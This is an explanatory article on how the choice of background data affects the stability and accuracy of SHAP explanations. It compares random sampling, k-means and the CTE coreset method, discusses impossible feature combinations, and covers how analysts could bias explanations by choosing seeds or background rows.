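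If two runs both land close to the full-data explanation, they must also be close to each other, because the distance between them is at most the sum of their errors. However, an explainer can be repeatable without being accurate. In the example with the numbers 0 to 7, an explainer that always used 6 and 7 as its background would return −17.5 on every run, although the full-data SHAP value is 7.5.

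Small errors in the attributions can change how features rank. Suppose the full-data explanation attributes 0.050 of an applicant's risk score to debt and 0.049 to income. An error of just over 0.0005 in each number, in opposite directions, would rank income first. The attributions would barely change, but an applicant who asked for the main reason would be told income instead of debt.

### An independent test of repeatability

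Hwang and colleagues measured run-to-run disagreement directly on four main datasets: German Credit, Diabetes, Give Me Some Credit and ACS Income, which comes from a US census survey. They trained five types of model on each: a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model, an ordinary neural network and an FT-Transformer, which adapts the transformer architecture to tables. They then held each model fixed and ran SHAP five times, drawing 100 new background points each time.

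They chose the points by random sampling, k-means, CTE or prediction-stratified sampling. The last method sorts the training rows into five groups by the model's prediction and draws 20 rows from each.

The researchers compared all ten pairs of the five runs for every input. The disagreement looked negligible when measured by the straight-line distance between two explanations, since almost no pair exceeded a threshold that the researchers derived from randomly generated attributions. The rankings were much less stable. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs chose different sets of top three features in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method (random, stratified or CTE).

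For the FT-Transformer, the researchers also counted how often the runs disagreed about which feature was most important. The table includes a fifth dataset, Arrhythmia, which they added to test a model with many features.

| Dataset | Inputs explained | Pairs of runs that disagree, random → CTE | Inputs with any disagreement in five runs, random → CTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (16 features) | 198 | 4.4% → 4.9% | 8.1% → 10.1% |
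| Diabetes (8 features) | 79 | 5.9% → 7.3% | 11.4% → 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit (10 features) | 9,000 | 42.9% → 32.0% | 67.7% → 62.0% |
| Arrhythmia (278 features) | 84 | 36.0% → 34.0% | 54.8% → 52.4% |

On Give Me Some Credit, CTE cut the disagreement between pairs by about a quarter, but most applicants still got at least two different leading features across five runs.

The slightly worse results on German Credit and Diabetes are weak evidence. They amount to four more applicants out of 198 and three more patients out of 79. Both datasets are also too small for CTE to help much. Diabetes has 313 training rows, so a sample of 100 contains almost a third of them, and Baniecki and colleagues left datasets of this size out of their own tests. Every figure in the table is also based on only five background samples per method, even where those samples were used to explain 9,000 inputs.

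Coalition sampling also adds noise on some of these datasets. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, so coalition sampling cannot explain the disagreement there. It can explain disagreement on German Credit, where the neural models' top three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons when they used all 790 training rows as background. Arrhythmia has 278 features, so an explainer can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the coalitions, which probably explains why CTE made so little difference on that dataset.

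Using more background points makes the explanations more reliable, but the improvement is slow. With random sampling on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the FT-Transformer's top three features differed in 49% of comparisons at 100 points and still in 19% at 1,600.

Retraining the same type of model also changes the explanations, and a better background doesn't reduce this variation. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, but on the two large ones it changed them less.

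Explanations can also be unstable when the model's prediction is confident. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but with random sampling, no feature ranked in that applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explainer several times and reporting the range of each feature's attribution and rank.

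### How the test fits the authors' stability claim

Baniecki and colleagues' stability figure of about 50% refers to a fall in the spread of the error, not in how much explanations differ between runs. An MCML article nevertheless describes the explanations as about 50% more consistent, after opening with a user who reruns a feature-importance plot and gets different top features.

The 50% figure and Hwang and colleagues' results can both be true. Suppose two features have slightly different attributions in the full-data explanation, and each run adds normally distributed noise to the difference. If the true difference is half the standard deviation of the noise, two runs rank the two features in different orders about 43% of the time. Cutting the noise by 40% lowers this to about 32%. These numbers are close to the ones for Give Me Some Credit. Real inputs have gaps of many sizes, so the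 match does not prove that CTE cut the noise by 40%, but the example shows how a large reduction in error can improve rankings only modestly.

The results on accuracy are harder to reconcile. Hwang and colleagues also compared the explanations with ones that used the whole training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between the two ranged from 0.006 to 0.009 across the five models with CTE, and from 0.006 to 0.010 with random sampling. Baniecki and colleagues had found that CTE reduced Kernel-SHAP's error by 39% on the same dataset.

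Part of the gap may come from a flaw in the comparison. For some neural networks, the model outputs differed between the sampled runs and the full-data runs, by as much as 0.22 for the FT-Transformer. Some of the measured distance is therefore unrelated to the background and could hide an improvement.

The tree models do not have this problem, but CTE's worst result was for one of them, the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit. The top three features there differed from the full-data top three in 16% of cases with CTE, compared with 6% with random sampling. For a neural network on the same dataset, however, Baniecki and colleagues had found that CTE was better than random sampling at identifying the five most important features.

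One possible reason is that the theory of kernel thinning does not cover the jumps in a decision tree's output. The five coresets may also have been unrepresentative by chance.

The way Hwang and colleagues ran CTE may matter too. They used exactly 100 points, but the published procedure returns about √n, which is more than 100 for Give Me Some Credit and fewer than 30 for German Credit and Diabetes. They do not explain how they reached 100. Discarding coreset points at random, or adding random rows to a small coreset, would lose some of the benefit. CTE also needs the features to be on a common scale before compression, and they do not mention doing this.

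On this evidence, CTE probably reduces disagreement between runs on large datasets with few features, though disagreement about the feature ranking probably falls by much less than half. The decision-tree result is a reason to check CTE on the model being explained before relying on the top features it identifies.

### K-means is stable but less accurate

K-means gave the most repeatable explanations in Hwang and colleagues' test but often the least accurate ones, so repeatability alone was a poor basis for choosing a method. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, its average distance from the full-data explanation was 0.026 to 0.051, roughly three to eight times the distance for random sampling or CTE. For the decision tree, the top three features from k-means differed from the full-data top three in 89% of cases.

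The cause here is more likely to be averaging. A k-means centre replaces many different rows with one typical row, which removes the variation inside the cluster, and a model with curves or jumps responds to that variation. Missing weights probably worsened the k-medoids results in Baniecki and colleagues' tests, but they are not the cause here because Kernel-SHAP weights each k-means centre by the size of its cluster.

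Hwang and colleagues point out that an explanation computed with k-means arguably measures something different, since it compares the input with a summarized population instead of the real one. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but it does little to help a user who chose k-means to save time and expected roughly the same explanation.

### A better sample does not make the method faithful

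An explanation can be exact and repeatable but still misleading. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old whose loan application a model rejects. The dataset has a column for age and another for life stage, and age fully determines life stage. Kernel-SHAP fills the columns independently, so it runs the model on combinations such as a person who is 35 and "older". It ranks life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues exclude the impossible combinations, that attribution drops to zero and age ranks first. They calculated both versions using every background point and every coalition, so neither contains sampling error.

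They also built a model whose correct explanation they knew. It outputs 1 if age is over 50 and 0 otherwise, plus an extra term when age and life stage contradict each other, which never happens in the data. Because Kernel-SHAP created such contradictions in 31.8% of its coalitions, it ranked life stage first more often as they enlarged the extra term.

Whether Kernel-SHAP is wrong here depends on what the user wants to know. The attribution accurately describes the model as a mathematical function, because life stage does affect the output when the input describes a person who could not exist. But it doesn't reflect the data, because life stage never affects a decision about a real applicant.

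CTE does not resolve this dispute. Every row in its coreset is real, but SHAP still mixes values from the applicant with values from the row, so some of the combinations describe people who could not exist.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, RelShap, extracts rules such as "age determines life stage" from the database and allows only combinations that satisfy them. But if the dataset is small, RelShap can extract and enforce rules that are not true in general. It works with any method of choosing background data, so an analyst could in principle combine it with CTE.

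### Manipulating the sample

An analyst who wants a particular explanation can rerun the explainer until a random sample produces it, or pick the background rows deliberately. Gabriel Laberge and others published an algorithm for picking them in 2023. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that CTE could reduce the risk of biased sampling and prevent people from searching for a favourable random seed, but they did not test either idea.

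An analyst who tries several seeds to get a preferred explanation has less to choose from with CTE, because its errors vary less. Some choice remains, since different seeds still give different coresets. In Hwang and colleagues' test on Give Me Some Credit, five seeds produced more than one leading feature for 62% of applicants with CTE, compared with 68% with random sampling. CTE also adds settings that an analyst can adjust, such as the kernel width, the encoding of categories and the size of the coreset. Agreeing on the seed and the settings in advance would prevent this kind of selection, but agreeing on a seed does the same for random sampling.

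CTE helps against deliberate bias only if somebody checks. A lender could hand-pick its background rows and claim that CTE selected them. An auditor with the dataset, the code and the seed could rerun the compression and check whether it selects the same rows. The auditor could also measure the MMD between the lender's rows and the full data. This would expose a crude bias but might miss a subtler one, because a background with a fairly low MMD can still shift the attribution of one feature. An auditor who has both the data and the model would do better to recompute the explanation without the lender's sample.

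### Explanations for questioning a model

How much these remaining errors matter depends on who reads the explanation. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that research on explanations has concentrated on justifying decisions to the people they affect and has neglected tools that help developers question their models and find faults. Biecek is also an author of CTE, but the CTE paper does not cite this argument, so it is context rather than part of the case for the method.

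CTE is better suited to questioning a model than to explaining a decision to the person affected. A developer who suspects that a model relies on the wrong feature can follow an explanation with further tests, so a swap between two nearly tied features does little harm. Biecek and Samek also want developers to compare several equally accurate models. This requires many explanations, so the savings in model evaluations accumulate. A rejected applicant usually sees one explanation and cannot rerun it. If the leading feature depends on the random seed, the applicant may spend a year paying down debt when income mattered just as much.

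Biecek and Samek also list as a fallacy the belief that a "true explanation" exists and that methods should approximate it. They object to grading explanations against an outside standard, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour, because a mismatch may come from a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. In evaluating CTE, Baniecki and colleagues use "ground truth" in a different sense, to mean the full-data explanation, which is the output of the same method with more computation. Matching it shows that the compression worked, but not whether the explanation method was worth using.

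### Later work and uptake

The code attracted little attention at first. Its GitHub repository had six stars in March 2025, a month before the paper appeared at ICLR, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. That count is too early to show how many people adopted the method after the conference, and it leaves out anyone who applies the method through the separate package that supplies Compress++.

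Other researchers continue to develop background samples for SHAP without reference to CTE. In *EMS Coreset*, Yin, Liu and Wang (2026) propose a softer version of k-means in which each row belongs partly to several centres and each centre is weighted by its total share of the rows. The method's running time grows linearly with the number of rows, and it builds a coreset more than 100 times faster than an earlier method based on the same measure of distance between datasets.

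They tested it with 64 background points on two datasets and measured the average distance from the full-data SHAP values. The error was 12% lower than with k-means on census data and 25% lower on a diabetes dataset with 89 test cases. However, k-means had the smaller worst-case error on the census data. Their k-means centres all had equal weight, unlike those in Hwang and colleagues' test, so part of the improvement may come from adding weights.

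Yin and colleagues did not compare their method with CTE or random sampling in this test. The method's centres are also weighted averages rather than real rows, so it could share the weakness that Hwang and colleagues found in k-means. A direct comparison would need to give both methods the same number of points and check the rankings as well as the average error.
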